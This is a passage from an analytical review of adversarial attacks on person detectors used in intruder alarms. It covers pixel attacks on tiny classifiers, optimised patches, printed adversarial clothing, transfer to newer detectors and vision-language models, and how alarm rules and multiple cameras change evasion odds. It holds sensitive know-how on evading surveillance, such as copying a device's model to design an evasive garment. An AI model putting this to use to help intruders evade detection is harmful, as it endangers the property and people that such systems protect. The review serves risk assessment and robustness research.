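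Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.05 × √9,216, or about 0.05, which is roughly a hundredth of the shift an attacker can cause. A model can therefore work well on images with random noise and still fail on images with noise computed by an attacker.

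A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because it passes the image through many nonlinear layers. For small changes to a given image, however, the score's sensitivity to each pixel (its slope) acts as a weight. These slopes change as the image changes, so a white-box attacker usually recalculates them after each small step, and the linear sum only roughly predicts how far the score will move.

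The argument holds well in practice when the attacker knows the model. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) attacked a small network for Visual Wake Words, the two-label benchmark for person detection. The network takes colour images, so it has 27,648 inputs. One white-box attack reduced its accuracy on the test images from 91.3% to 0% while changing each input by no more than about 0.01. A set of attacks called AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 1.3% with smaller changes.

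Another attack in the same study also reduced accuracy to 0% by altering only about 46 of the 27,648 inputs, some by around a third of the full range. Having only two labels therefore did not protect this network from either attack.

### Attacks on models in cheap devices

The cheapest chips usually run a quantized version of the network, in which developers have converted the weights and intermediate results to whole numbers with only 256 possible values. The score then moves in small jumps, and a change to the image that is too small to cause a jump has no effect on it, so the attacker cannot calculate useful slopes directly.

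Costa and Pinto avoided this problem by computing the changes on the full-precision network and then applying them to the rounded one. An attack that minimizes the size of the change lost most of its effect and left accuracy at 69.9%, since rounding can erase very small changes. The two strongest attacks still reduced accuracy to 3.3% and 2.2%.

The attacks were much less successful without the full-precision network. Two methods that use only the final label did not reduce the rounded model's 91% accuracy. A method that also uses the model's scores reduced accuracy to 64.6%, but it changed some inputs by about a third of the full range.

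Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, tested whether an attacker without access to a model could attack it by copying its behaviour. They used three NUCLEO microcontroller boards, each with a small image sensor. They replaced the sensor with another microcontroller, which fed stored images into the board and read the resulting labels. The researchers used 50,000 such queries to train a substitute model, computed image changes on the substitute, and tested them on the original. They estimated from measured query speeds that collecting the 50,000 answers would take half an hour on the fastest board and 2.2 hours on the slowest.

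The model was 86.1% accurate on Visual Wake Words before the attacks. A one-step attack lowered its accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, and a multi-step attack lowered it by 10.4. Both attacks changed each input by up to about 0.03. On a task with ten classes of everyday objects and animals, the multi-step attack lowered the target model's accuracy by 47.3 points.

Huckelberry and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the smaller effect. First, a two-label model has a single, simpler boundary, so the attacker must push an image further to cross it, and there are no neighbouring classes for the image to land in by accident. Second, a yes-or-no answer gives the attacker less information about the model, so the attacker's copy of it is cruder.

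Costa and Pinto's results fit the second reason better. On the same benchmark, they drove accuracy almost to zero with changes about a third as large, so small changes were enough for an attacker who knew where the decision boundary lay. The substitute in *Breaking TinyML* was also poor. Its accuracy was 70% to 72%, compared with 85.6% for the original. It agreed with the original on 79% to 82% of images, but with only two labels, random guessing would agree on half. Agreement of about 83% on the ten-class task shows a much better copy.

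#### Missed people and invented people

Neither study's accuracy figures separate missed people from false detections. The attacks pushed every image towards the wrong label, so some were meant to make empty scenes register as containing a person, which would not help an intruder.

If 47% of the test images show a person, as in the full dataset, a loss of 12.7 points could mean that recall fell by 27 points, that the attack hid nobody, or anything in between.

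This uncertainty nearly disappears for the strongest attacks. If a model classifies only 3.3% of images correctly, its recall would be just 7% even if every correctly classified image showed a person.

#### What the severity score leaves out

The medium severity score of 4.2 from *TinyML Security* would be the same for a loss of 13 points and a loss of 90. The paper also gives model copying a score of 4.2, as a separate attack. *Breaking TinyML* combines the two attacks, and the combination could be more serious than either score suggests if one copied model helped an attacker against every device of the same type.

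The combined attack makes little sense against a single camera, because someone who can feed images into the chip could feed it a picture of an empty yard. The more realistic danger is that an attacker buys a device, copies its model at home and designs a garment to wear in front of other devices of that type. Huckelberry and colleagues raise this possibility in *Breaking TinyML* but did not test a garment.

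### The 2019 patch that hid people

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used a patch to hide people from a detector. They believed it was the first such attack on a class as varied as people. Earlier attacks on detectors had mostly targeted objects such as stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, pose and size, so a single patch design had to work on many different bodies.

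They attacked YOLOv2, from a widely used family of fast detectors. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 calculates an object score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all, and a set of class scores, which indicate what the object is. To design the patch, a computer searched for the picture with the lowest value of

*L* = *α* · *L*ₙₚₛ + *β* · *L*ₜᵥ + *L*ₒᵦⱼ

*L*ₙₚₛ measures printability by adding up the distance from each pixel's colour in the patch to the nearest colour an ordinary printer can produce. *L*ₜᵥ measures smoothness by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search away from speckled designs. *L*ₒᵦⱼ is the highest object score in the image. The constants *α* and *β* set the weights of the printability and smoothness terms.

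Using the highest score makes sense for an attack on an alarm, because one remaining detection box is enough to set it off. The computer pasted the patch onto people in photographs, varied its angle, size and brightness, and ran the detector. It then adjusted the patch to lower *L* and repeated these steps. The detector stayed the same throughout.

Thys and colleagues compared several versions on a test set of pedestrian photographs:

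| Patch on the person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Computed to lower the class score for "person" | 77.58% |
| Computed to lower the object score multiplied by the class score | 39.31% |
| Computed to lower the object score | 26.46% |

The top row shows 100% because the researchers used the detector's own detections on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers. They did not count anyone it had missed, so the figure does not mean the detector was perfect.

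The noise patch is an important control because any square on a person's chest hides part of the body. Noise lowered recall by about 13 points, and the best patch lowered it by nearly 74. If the best patch would also have hidden everyone the noise patch hid, its computed design hid about 70% of the people still detected with the noise patch. The class-score patch lowered recall by less than ten points more than noise did.

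A patch that lowers the "person" class score tends to raise the score of another class, because the class scores compete with one another. One of the patches that targeted both the class score and the object score came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. In such cases the detector still draws a box, but with a different label, and the attack may fail on a model that has no teddy bear class. Lowering the object score removes the box whatever its class, so the patch doesn't need to resemble anything.

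That explains why the object-score patch is the more useful design, but not entirely why its recall figure is so much better. If a test counts only boxes labelled "person", making the detector label someone as a teddy bear should also count as a success. The object score may have been easier to lower because it is a single number with no competing class to raise. Thys and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

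Their result was also specific to one detector. They reported that the patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them.

### Transfer to newer detectors

An intruder who doesn't have the camera's model needs a pattern that transfers to it from another model, and many published patterns transfer poorly. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven earlier patterns, all computed on YOLOv2, by rendering people in patterned clothing against backgrounds from roadside cameras. Against YOLOv2, the patterns succeeded in 40% to 69% of cases, compared with 13% to 17% for plain or random ones. On three YOLO detectors from 2023 to 2025, however, recall stayed between 92% and 98% for six of the seven. With the seventh, AdvReal, recall was 83% on YOLOv8, 86% on YOLOv10 and 93% on YOLOv12. The comparison has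 no figure for plain clothing on the newer detectors, so some of these misses may not be due to the patterns.

The researchers' own pattern transferred better. It succeeded in 90% of cases against YOLOv2 and reduced recall to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10. On YOLOv12, the newest model, recall was still 92%. The YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 models were the smallest versions in their series, and larger versions may resist the pattern better.

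Huang and colleagues also tested D-DETR, a 2020 detector built on a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another. Patterns computed on YOLO detectors succeeded against D-DETR in 16% to 62% of cases, while a pattern computed on D-DETR succeeded against YOLO detectors in about 74%. Using a transformer therefore does not guarantee safety, and the transfer rate in one direction is a poor predictor of the rate in the other.

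For Faster R-CNN, one of their comparisons gives 4% to 30% for patterns computed on YOLO detectors, while another gives 79% for the new YOLOv2 pattern. These figures are difficult to reconcile, so neither is a firm basis for judging how vulnerable that detector is.

Such figures are hard to interpret partly because they depend on how success is defined. A researcher may count a detection only if the model's box overlaps the correct box by enough, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In Huang and colleagues' test on YOLOv2, a plain white patch counted as a successful attack in 17% of cases when the required overlap was 50%, and in 99% when it was 90%. In most cases at the 90% threshold, the model still drew a box around the person, which would have set off an alarm, but the box did not fit closely enough to count as a detection.

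*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage patterns on several YOLO detectors. On average, the patterns lowered average precision by about 37% compared with reference patterns. Average precision reflects both missed people and false boxes across all thresholds. The effect is substantial, but the tests covered only one family of detectors.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found much less transfer. Patches from attacks on image classifiers lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN and YOLO versions 8 to 11 by only 3 to 4.4 points across the object classes in the COCO photographs. Patches and image noise together lowered it by 16 to 21 points. The paper gives no result for noise alone, so the patches may have contributed little to the larger fall.

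Someone who prints a design from an old paper will therefore probably fail against a recent detector. A newly computed pattern is more likely to work, especially if its designer used a detector from the same family as the target. However, even the best new pattern in Huang and colleagues' comparison had almost no effect on YOLOv12.

### Vision-language models

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction and produce text. Such a model can give the coordinates of a box around a person when asked to locate them. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared five small models of this type with six detectors in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They computed a separate patch for each of the eleven, with full access to the model, then pasted it onto the person in each of 331 single-person photographs.

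The control was a plain grey patch, and an attack counted only on photographs where the model could still locate the person with the grey patch. An attack succeeded if the model returned no box or put its box in the wrong place. The right-hand column shows how often the model returned no box.

| Model | Type | Attack success rate | No box at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3% | 72.8% |
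| YOLO26s | Detector | 65.3% | 62.2% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Transformer-based detector | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Transformer-based detector with text input | 63.6% | 49.4% |
| Grounding DINO Base | Transformer-based detector with text input | 54.9% | 29.9% |
| YOLO-World | Detector with text input | 18.2% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language model | 57.7% | 56.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language model | 55.2% | 53.4% |
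| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language model | 20.1% | 0.0% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language model | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language model | 9.2% | 0.7% |

The two groups overlap, so replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not necessarily make a system safer. Liang and colleagues link how a model fails to the format of its output. InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin each box with a special piece of text, and a patch that makes this text unlikely removes the whole box. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text, and patches could move their boxes but almost never stopped them from appearing.

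Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because it gives the rest of the system no sign that anything is wrong. This is reasonable for a robot or a car, which has to locate the person. For an intruder alarm, a missing box is more dangerous, because a misplaced one still triggers the alert, and a guard who looks at the picture will probably see the person.

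By that standard Qwen3-VL and LFM2.5-VL look perfect, but every photograph contained a person, so the test could not show whether either model would also return a box for an empty yard. According to Liang and colleagues, models of this kind write coordinates whether or not the target is visible. A model that returned boxes for empty scenes would set off the alarm constantly. A fair test for security would include empty scenes and a prompt asking whether anybody is there.

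The failure rate also depends on how the instruction to the model is worded. With the wording used to compute its patch, MiniCPM failed on 9.2% of the photographs, but with another wording and the same patch, it failed on 42.7%. InternVL3's failure rate fell from 57.7% to as low as 28.0% when the wording changed. A rate measured with one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a product that uses different wording will fail.

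None of these figures measures transfer, because Liang and colleagues attacked each model with its own patch and left black-box tests to future work. However, 41 of their photographs provide a small accidental test, because they show people in shirts with adversarial patterns designed for older detectors. With no new patch added, nine of the eleven models located all 41 people, one missed one person, and one missed two. This suggests that these older patterns don't work on new models, but the sample is small and nobody designed the shirts to fool these models.

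### What an intruder can actually change

The attacks that reduced accuracy on Visual Wake Words almost to zero altered values throughout the picture, often including the wall and sky behind the person. They also computed a new set of changes for each image. An intruder cannot control the background and must choose what to wear before the camera takes the picture. The camera then adds noise and may compress the image, which could disturb changes as small as 0.01.

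Clothing allows much larger changes in a small area. In the linear example, suppose a garment fills a tenth of the frame and can change each of its 922 pixels by 0.5. If every change lowers the total, it falls by about 23, five times as much as in the whole-image attack.

An adversarial pattern has its full effect only when each colour lines up with the right pixel. If the wearer steps sideways, the colours fall on different weights. In a linear model whose weights vary at random, the typical change in the model's output is then less than 1. Patch designers therefore compute patterns that work on average over many positions, which makes them somewhat less effective on each image.

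Distance reduces the effect further. A person who barely meets the Visual Wake Words labelling rule covers about 46 pixels, perhaps five wide and nine high. A square patch half as wide as that person covers about six pixels and, in the linear example, could shift the total by no more than 0.15. The model may well miss somebody so far away, but probably not because of the patch.

Neither Costa and Pinto nor Huckelberry and colleagues tested a wearable patch on a two-label classifier, so their results do not show how often a person in a printed shirt would get past a cheap camera. The results do show that someone who can edit the image can fool such a model, and that knowing the model helps greatly.

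The patch experiments come closer to that situation because they change only a small part of the picture. But software places the patch in a chosen position on the body and reproduces its colours exactly. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists other problems a printed pattern has to withstand, including changes in light and viewing angle, limited camera resolution and printing errors. Huang and colleagues accounted for folds and body shape by rendering clothed figures, but they too warn that success in digital tests does not reliably predict success with real objects.

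A failure on stored images is more informative than a success. If a pattern can't hide someone when software places it perfectly and reproduces every colour, a printed copy is unlikely to do better against the same model.

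## Printed patterns and clothing tested in front of cameras

To hide an intruder, an adversarial pattern must be printed on paper or cloth, worn, and captured by a camera, and each of these steps alters the pattern.

### From the file to the camera's picture

Ink on fabric can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, so the printed pattern differs from the computed one. When the cloth folds, a crease hides a strip of the design and brings the parts on either side together, and new creases form with every step. An arm or a bag strap may cover more. If the wearer turns 60 degrees away from the camera, a flat design on the chest appears half as wide. Light and shade shift the colours. The camera adjusts brightness and colour, smooths out noise and usually compresses the picture, and the detector's software then resizes the frame.

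In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which step between digital and physical tests weakens adversarial patches most. They printed 20 photographs of people, laid paper patches on them like paper-doll clothes, and photographed the result. Even without movement or folds in cloth, the patches worked less well than in digital tests, and only slightly better than full-size posters held by a real person. The researchers concluded that the imaging process, including pixelation and compression, causes most of the loss. The test did not fully separate the camera's effect from the printer's, but they considered the printouts very accurate.

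### Designing for many conditions at once

The usual remedy is to look for a pattern that works fairly well under many conditions instead of perfectly under one. As with the 2019 patch, software tries the pattern on many photographs with random changes in angle, size and light. It then searches for the pattern *p* with the lowest average person score:

average score = [*s*(*p*, *c*₁) + … + *s*(*p*, *c*ₙ)] / *n*

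Here *s*(*p*, *c*ᵢ) is the detector's score for the wearer when the pattern *p* appears under conditions *c*ᵢ. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation.

Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5 and there are five test conditions. One pattern lowers the score to 0.1 from the front but leaves it at 0.8 in the other four conditions, so it averages 0.66 and hides its wearer only from the front. A second pattern lowers the score to 0.4 in all five, so it has the lower average and hides its wearer every time.

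A lower average doesn't always mean better hiding, though. A third pattern that gives 0.2 in three conditions and 0.6 in two has the lowest average so far, 0.36. But the detector finds its wearer in two of the five conditions, so an intruder would be better off with the second pattern.

The method prepares a pattern only for the changes the designer simulates, and simulating more of them may not help much. Hu, Kung and colleagues tested this in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), using stored images and YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector. With the patch in its ideal position, the detector's average precision was 8.7%, on a scale where its results on the unaltered images count as 100%. When the researchers applied all their simulated changes at once, average precision rose to 63.4%. Designing the patch for all those changes lowered it only to 60.4%.

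A plain grey patch in the ideal position gave 64.7%, so the computed patch showed little advantage under the harshest simulated conditions. The comparison isn't exact, because the grey patch did not undergo the same changes. Hu, Kung and colleagues suspect that their method was too restrictive, because they used an image generator to make the patch look natural, which leaves fewer patterns to choose from.

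### The first shirts

In 2019, Thys and colleagues showed that a patch on a piece of cardboard could hide a person from a detector, but they did not measure how often it worked in front of a camera. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern on a T-shirt and filmed people walking. They shot their 24 test videos, 928 frames in total, in four settings, including a lift, a hallway and a street. Each video shows two or three people, one of them wearing the patterned shirt.

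A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the person in ordinary clothes. The second condition excludes frames where the detector misses everyone, for instance because of blur. At the threshold Xu and colleagues used, both detectors found more than 97% of people in ordinary clothes.

The shirt's pattern evaded YOLOv2 in 74% of frames when software inserted it into the video and in 57% when a person wore it. Against Faster R-CNN, the rates were 61% and 47%. The paper reports that the success rate fell by around 10% when a person wore the shirt, which fits only the indoor videos. Overall, the rate fell by 17 percentage points for YOLOv2 and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Outdoors, the shirt evaded YOLOv2 in only 47% of frames.

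A version with finer detail had the best result in the digital test against YOLOv2, at 82%, but another pattern worked better on cloth. The finer version reached only 51% on cloth, probably because the camera could not capture the detail.

Xu and colleagues simulated how fabric deforms on a moving body when they designed their printed shirt. The shirt evaded the YOLOv2 detector in 57% of frames, compared with 37% for a version designed without the simulation and 18% for a shirt made with the 2019 patch method.

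Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding simulated folds made the shirt less effective, which they attributed to the harder optimisation problem. They photographed one person in eight shirts at ten places, from the front and the back and at two distances. The two results may be compatible, because Xu and colleagues measured the folds of a real shirt on video, while Wu and colleagues used random ones.

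The best of the eight shirts evaded YOLOv2 about half the time, and the shirts did not transfer well to other detectors. With only 40 photographs per shirt, the margin of error is about ±15 percentage points. The true margin is wider because all the photographs show the same person in the same ten places.

Wu and colleagues counted an attack as fully successful if the detector drew no box for the wearer, and as partly successful if a box covered less than half of the person. When the detector did find the wearer of a shirt, it often drew several fragmentary boxes. This sharply lowers average precision, but a single fragment is enough to trigger an intruder alarm.

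The study's poster tests covered 15 places and included a useful control, a poster of the YOLOv2 pattern turned upside down. It had the same colours and shapes but performed poorly, which shows that a loud print is not enough to fool a detector.

*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reported higher success rates against YOLOv2 with its printed clothes: up to 100% on people standing still and up to 77% on people moving, compared with 86.6% in digital tests. The rates for printed clothes are best cases, so the 100% does not mean that printing improved the pattern. The drop between standing and moving is more informative, because an intruder has to walk.

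Most of these shirts targeted YOLOv2 (2017) or Faster R-CNN (2015), so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The tests showed that a pattern can still fool a detector when printed on a shirt and worn.

### Ordinary-looking designs and whole garments

A bright, computed pattern may fool the software but still attract a guard's attention, so Hu, Kung and colleagues wanted a patch that looks like an ordinary picture, such as a dog. In a survey of 24 people, 8% said that a patch from the 2019 study looked natural, compared with 67% and 75% for two of the new patches. The participants judged the pictures on their own, though, not on a stranger near a guarded building.

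In the camera test, one person in a patterned shirt and another in an ordinary shirt stood about two metres from the camera and moved a step in each direction. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt. It detected the person in the patterned shirt in 24% of cases in a laboratory and a living room, 38% in a hallway, and 43% to 44% on a balcony and a lawn. The two people did not swap shirts, so the test can't separate the effect of the shirt from differences in body or position, although those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

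A patch on the chest stops working when its wearer turns around. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests garments covered in a repeating pattern, any visible piece of which is meant to fool the detector. Three people wore each garment and turned slowly in a circle two metres from the camera, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway, which gave 192 frames per garment. As a control, the same people wore cloth with random colours.

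The patterned T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of frames, compared with 9% for random colours. A T-shirt designed for Faster R-CNN succeeded in 93%, compared with 0%. These rates are averages over nine detection thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so a system that runs at a low threshold would miss the wearer less often.

In one comparison, garments with more cloth fooled YOLOv2 more often. A dress succeeded in 89% of frames, a T-shirt in 77% and a skirt in 29%. Transfer between detectors was very uneven. The shirt designed for YOLOv2 never fooled Faster R-CNN, while the one designed for Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv2 in 62% of frames.

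Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, returned to natural-looking patches but edited the pixels directly instead of using an image generator. Their camera test used 100 samples of a person holding a printed patch. According to the supplement to *DAP*, the patch hid the person from YOLOv3-tiny in 75% of samples when the paper was flat and 65% when it was crumpled. Against the newer YOLOv7, it succeeded in 52%. (The supplement gives the detector's recall with the crumpled patch as 35% in one place and 45% in another. Only the first fits the 65%.)

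These figures provide little evidence about clothing. The supplement includes example pictures of T-shirts but no success rate for them, and holding a sheet of paper towards the camera is easier than keeping a shirt flat while walking.

The most recent of these studies is *VFACamou*, a June 2026 preprint by Yan, Liu and colleagues. They designed camouflage in military colours to hide people from drones, printed it on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, and used a drone to film one person outdoors in changing poses and at changing distances. The paper presents the success rates for five detectors only as a chart and reports no flight over the same person in ordinary clothes. People look small from a drone, so a detector may miss some of them whatever they wear. Without a control, the results cannot show how many misses the camouflage caused.

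In digital tests, a pattern designed on Faster R-CNN succeeded in 93% of cases against that detector and in 56% against YOLOv9. A pattern designed on YOLOv8 succeeded against YOLOv9 in only 14% of cases. Designing a pattern on a detector from the same family as the target therefore doesn't always give an attacker an advantage.

### When a lower score leaves the box in place

Yan, Liu and colleagues criticise patterns that only lower the person score, because the detector may still draw an accurate box around the wearer. If the threshold is 0.5 and a pattern lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.6, the alarm still goes off despite the large drop, and the box shows the guard where the wearer is.

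Their own method therefore aims to leave no person box above the threshold that overlaps the wearer. They consider an attack successful if the detector produces no confident box near the person or labels the person as something else.

This also affects how to read earlier results. Hu, Huang and colleagues counted a frame as a success unless a box overlapped the correct one by more than 50%. When Yan, Liu and colleagues tested the same type of texture digitally on Faster R-CNN, its success rate depended heavily on this requirement:

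| Overlap needed to count as a detection | Success of the 2022 texture | Success of VFACamou |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 93% |
| 30% | 37% | 93% |
| 10% | 12% | 93% |
| 1% | 8% | 93% |

So in about half of the cases, the detector drew a person box that touched the wearer but fitted badly, which would still have set off an intruder alarm. Some of the 93% that the 2022 study reported for its own shirt against Faster R-CNN may come from such frames, although the overlap requirement made almost no difference when Yan, Liu and colleagues ran the comparison on YOLOv8.

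### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table lists the main results. "AP" means the study measured average precision, where a lower figure is better for the attacker.

| Study | Detector attacked | People and places filmed | Comparison | What counts in the camera test | Digital result | Camera result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2; Faster R-CNN | Groups of two or three, four settings | Companion in ordinary clothes | Wearer missed and companion found | 74%; 61% | 57%; 47% |
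| Wu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | One wearer, ten places | Photographs without a pattern | No box for the wearer | AP falls from 63.6% to 10.7% | About 50% |
| Hu, Kung and colleagues | YOLOv4-tiny | One wearer, five places | Companion in an ordinary shirt | Wearer missed | AP falls from 100% to 8.7% | 56% to 76% |
| Hu, Huang and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Three wearers, two places | Cloth with random colours | No box with over 50% overlap, averaged over nine thresholds | AP falls from 100% to 36% | 74% |
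| Guesmi and colleagues | YOLOv3-tiny; YOLOv7 | 100 samples of a person holding a patch | No patch; an earlier patch | Person missed | AP falls from 100% to 6.5%; to 17.7% | 65% to 75%; 52% |
| Yan, Liu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | One wearer, filmed by drone | None reported | Person missed | 93% | Chart only |

The 74% and 57% success rates don't show which shirt is better, because the tests differed. Xu and colleagues filmed people walking, while the wearers in the 2022 study turned on the spot at a fixed distance. Definitions of success also differ. Suppose a detector draws no box in 50 of 100 frames, a badly fitting box in 20 and a good one in 30. The success rate is 50% under the rule Wu and colleagues use for a full success, but it could be 70% if a box needs 50% overlap to count as a detection.

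Subtracting the last column from the one before it also doesn't generally give the loss from printing, because only the study by Xu and colleagues measures the same thing before and after printing. Guesmi and colleagues, for example, describe their digital result against YOLOv7 as a success rate of 82%, but that number is 100 minus the average precision.

Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems. Guesmi and colleagues tested a patch of the kind that Hu, Kung and colleagues had developed, and found that it hid a person from YOLOv3-tiny in 20% to 30% of samples. Hu, Kung and colleagues had reported 56% to 76% in their own test on a different detector. The 2019 patch had also performed poorly when Xu and colleagues printed it on a shirt.

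Older patterns may do badly in such tests because they are weaker or because their original results were too favourable. But the testers are also presenting their own new pattern, so they have less reason to make the older ones perform well. In the 2022 study, Hu, Huang and colleagues copied the two rival patterns from the published papers, one of which had used different training data. Tests by a laboratory without a pattern to promote would be more convincing.

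### Angle, distance and camera

Xu and colleagues found that their shirt worked well up to an angle of 20 degrees and a distance of four metres. At 30 degrees, the success rate dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of sight, and beyond seven metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The shirt worked in 63% of frames when the wearer was running on the spot and in 32% when the wearer was sitting.

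These limits are hard to meet when a person approaches a security camera. If the camera is three metres above the ground and the pattern is on the chest, at 1.3 metres, the wearer has to be at least about five metres from the lens to keep the downward viewing angle within 20 degrees. At four metres, the angle is 25 degrees. If the limits that Xu and colleagues found also apply to cameras looking down, no spot in front of this one satisfies both the angle and distance limits. The shirt wouldn't fail completely just outside those limits, and a pattern designed for a high camera could do better.

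Designs that cover the whole garment work better when the wearer turns. The texture from 2022 almost always worked from directly in front or behind, but was weaker from the side, where the camera sees less cloth. Its success rate against YOLOv2 also fell with distance, from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at seven metres, where the garment covers about a nineteenth as many pixels and much of the design is lost. A camera that watches a fence or a car park usually has to detect people farther away than seven metres.

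In digital tests by Hu, Kung and colleagues, the detector was generally better at finding people who filled more than a fifth of the image than smaller ones, even though the patch grew with the person, so moving closer to the camera does not always help the evader. The patch also has to cover enough of the body. Halving its scale raised the detector's average precision from 17% to 75%.

The 2022 study shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on the wearer's apparent size. YOLOv3 has separate branches for large, medium and small objects. In the photographs used to design the texture, the medium-object branch produced most of the boxes, so the design probably worked mainly against that branch. The people in the test videos were outside its size range, so Hu, Huang and colleagues shrank the frames by half before running the detector. The 70% success rate applies to those smaller frames.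 An intruder cannot resize the camera's picture and will appear at a range of sizes while approaching.

Whether an attack works can also depend on the camera, even when the model is the same. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks on image classifiers that were tailored to one camera's lens or internal image processing. They made the model give a chosen wrong label in more than 90% of cases, but did not affect cameras with different optics or processing that used the same classifier. The work did not involve person detectors, and the attacks were meant to be specific to one camera, so an ordinary pattern may carry over between cameras much better. Still, even an attacker who knows the model can get a result when testing with a phone at home that the camera at the site doesn't reproduce.

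### How far the tests support a success rate

The number of frames overstates the size of these experiments. In the 2022 study, each garment was tested on 192 frames from six videos of three people. Neighbouring frames show the same person in the same light, so they provide much less information than 192 separate encounters would. The wearers were all between 21 and 26, and the results may differ for people with other builds or ways of moving.

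In most of the camera tests, the researchers also had full access to the detector and designed the pattern for it. Such tests can show whether evasion is possible, but the transfer results are more relevant to an intruder who doesn't know which model a site uses. Those results range from 0% to 90% in the 2022 study alone. The detectors were public models, most of them several years old. A manufacturer may have retrained its own version on footage from high cameras or added further checks.

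The published rates could also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Someone who knows the exact camera and its position can design a pattern for that view, buy the same equipment and practise. The published averages don't measure the success of this attacker or of a burglar who prints a pattern from the internet.

To estimate the risk at a particular site, its owner would need to film people walking the real approach in plain and in patterned clothes, using the installed camera at its normal detection threshold. Even if the system detected someone in patterned clothes in all of 30 independent approaches, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 10%.

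## From a missed frame to a missed intruder: video, several cameras and thermal sensors

The success rates for printed clothing mostly measure evasion in single frames. An intruder has to stay undetected for a whole approach, which can span hundreds of frames and several cameras. To estimate the risk of intrusion from a per-frame rate, we need to know how many detections trigger the alarm and whether misses tend to occur together.

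### How many detections the alarm requires

Suppose a detector finds the wearer of an adversarial pattern in 10% of frames, independently from one frame to the next. If one detection in ten frames is enough for an alarm, the chance that it sounds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A garment that works in 90% of frames therefore has about a two-in-three chance of failing at least once in ten frames. At ten frames a second, an intruder in view for half a minute appears in 300 frames and is almost certain to set off this alarm.

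Few owners would keep such a sensitive rule for long. If reflections cause a false detection in 2% of frames, again independently, 18% of ten-frame windows produce a false alarm. Requiring five detections in ten frames cuts that to less than one in a million. The stricter rule still works for people in ordinary clothes, because a detector that finds them in 90% of frames triggers the alarm more than 99.9% of the time. But the chance that the wearer of the pattern triggers an alarm drops from 65% to 0.16%, and it is still only about 5% over thirty separate ten-frame windows. The rule filters out both reflections and the evader because their detections are few and scattered.

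Requiring more detections before an alarm sounds helps even the wearer of a mediocre garment. One of the 2019 T-shirts evaded its detector in 57% of frames. If frames were independent, its wearer would have a 99.6% chance of setting off an alarm that requires one detection in ten frames, but only a 44% chance if the alarm requires five.

Real frames are not independent, and the table shows what happens to the 10% example when they agree with one another.

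| How the ten frames are related | Alarm after one detection | Alarm after five detections |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 65% | 0.16% |
| Two groups of five, identical within each group | 19% | 19% |
| All ten identical | 10% | 10% |

Correlation makes the sensitive rule easier to beat and the strict rule harder to beat. On a longer approach, the timing of the detections matters most. Suppose a garment has a 90% success rate, so the detector finds the intruder in ten of 100 frames. If the detections are evenly spaced, one in every ten frames, the five-detection alarm never sounds. If all ten come in a row, while the intruder turns sideways to climb a fence, both alarms sound.

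### Three cameras and one garment

The same arithmetic applies to several cameras. Suppose each of three cameras has a 10% chance of missing a person for an entire approach. If the misses are independent, all three miss one person in 1,000.

Now suppose a garment raises each camera's miss rate to 60%. All three cameras miss the wearer 21.6% of the time if their misses are still independent, and 60% of the time if they always coincide. A single camera is then six times as likely to miss the wearer, and all three together are at least 216 times as likely, so the owner loses most of the protection that the extra cameras provided.

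Cameras are likely to miss an intruder at the same time if they run the same model and view the intruder from the same side. Adding such cameras helps against a dirty lens or a cut cable, which affects one camera at a time, but much less against a pattern that works on all of them. The joint miss rate can also fall below 21.6%. For example, a chest print that works only from the front may hide its wearer from the camera they face but not from the other two, which view them from the side.

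Requiring two cameras to agree has the same drawback as requiring several frames. If the cameras' misses are independent, at least two of the three cameras detect a person in ordinary clothes 97% of the time, but the wearer of this garment only 35% of the time. If a detection by one camera is enough, the system detects the wearer 78% of the time.

### What tracking does with gaps

Most trackers run a detector on every frame and then link its boxes over time. For each person, the software uses past positions and speed to predict where the next box should be. It compares the predicted boxes with the new ones and chooses the pairing with the lowest total cost, where the cost of each pair is usually

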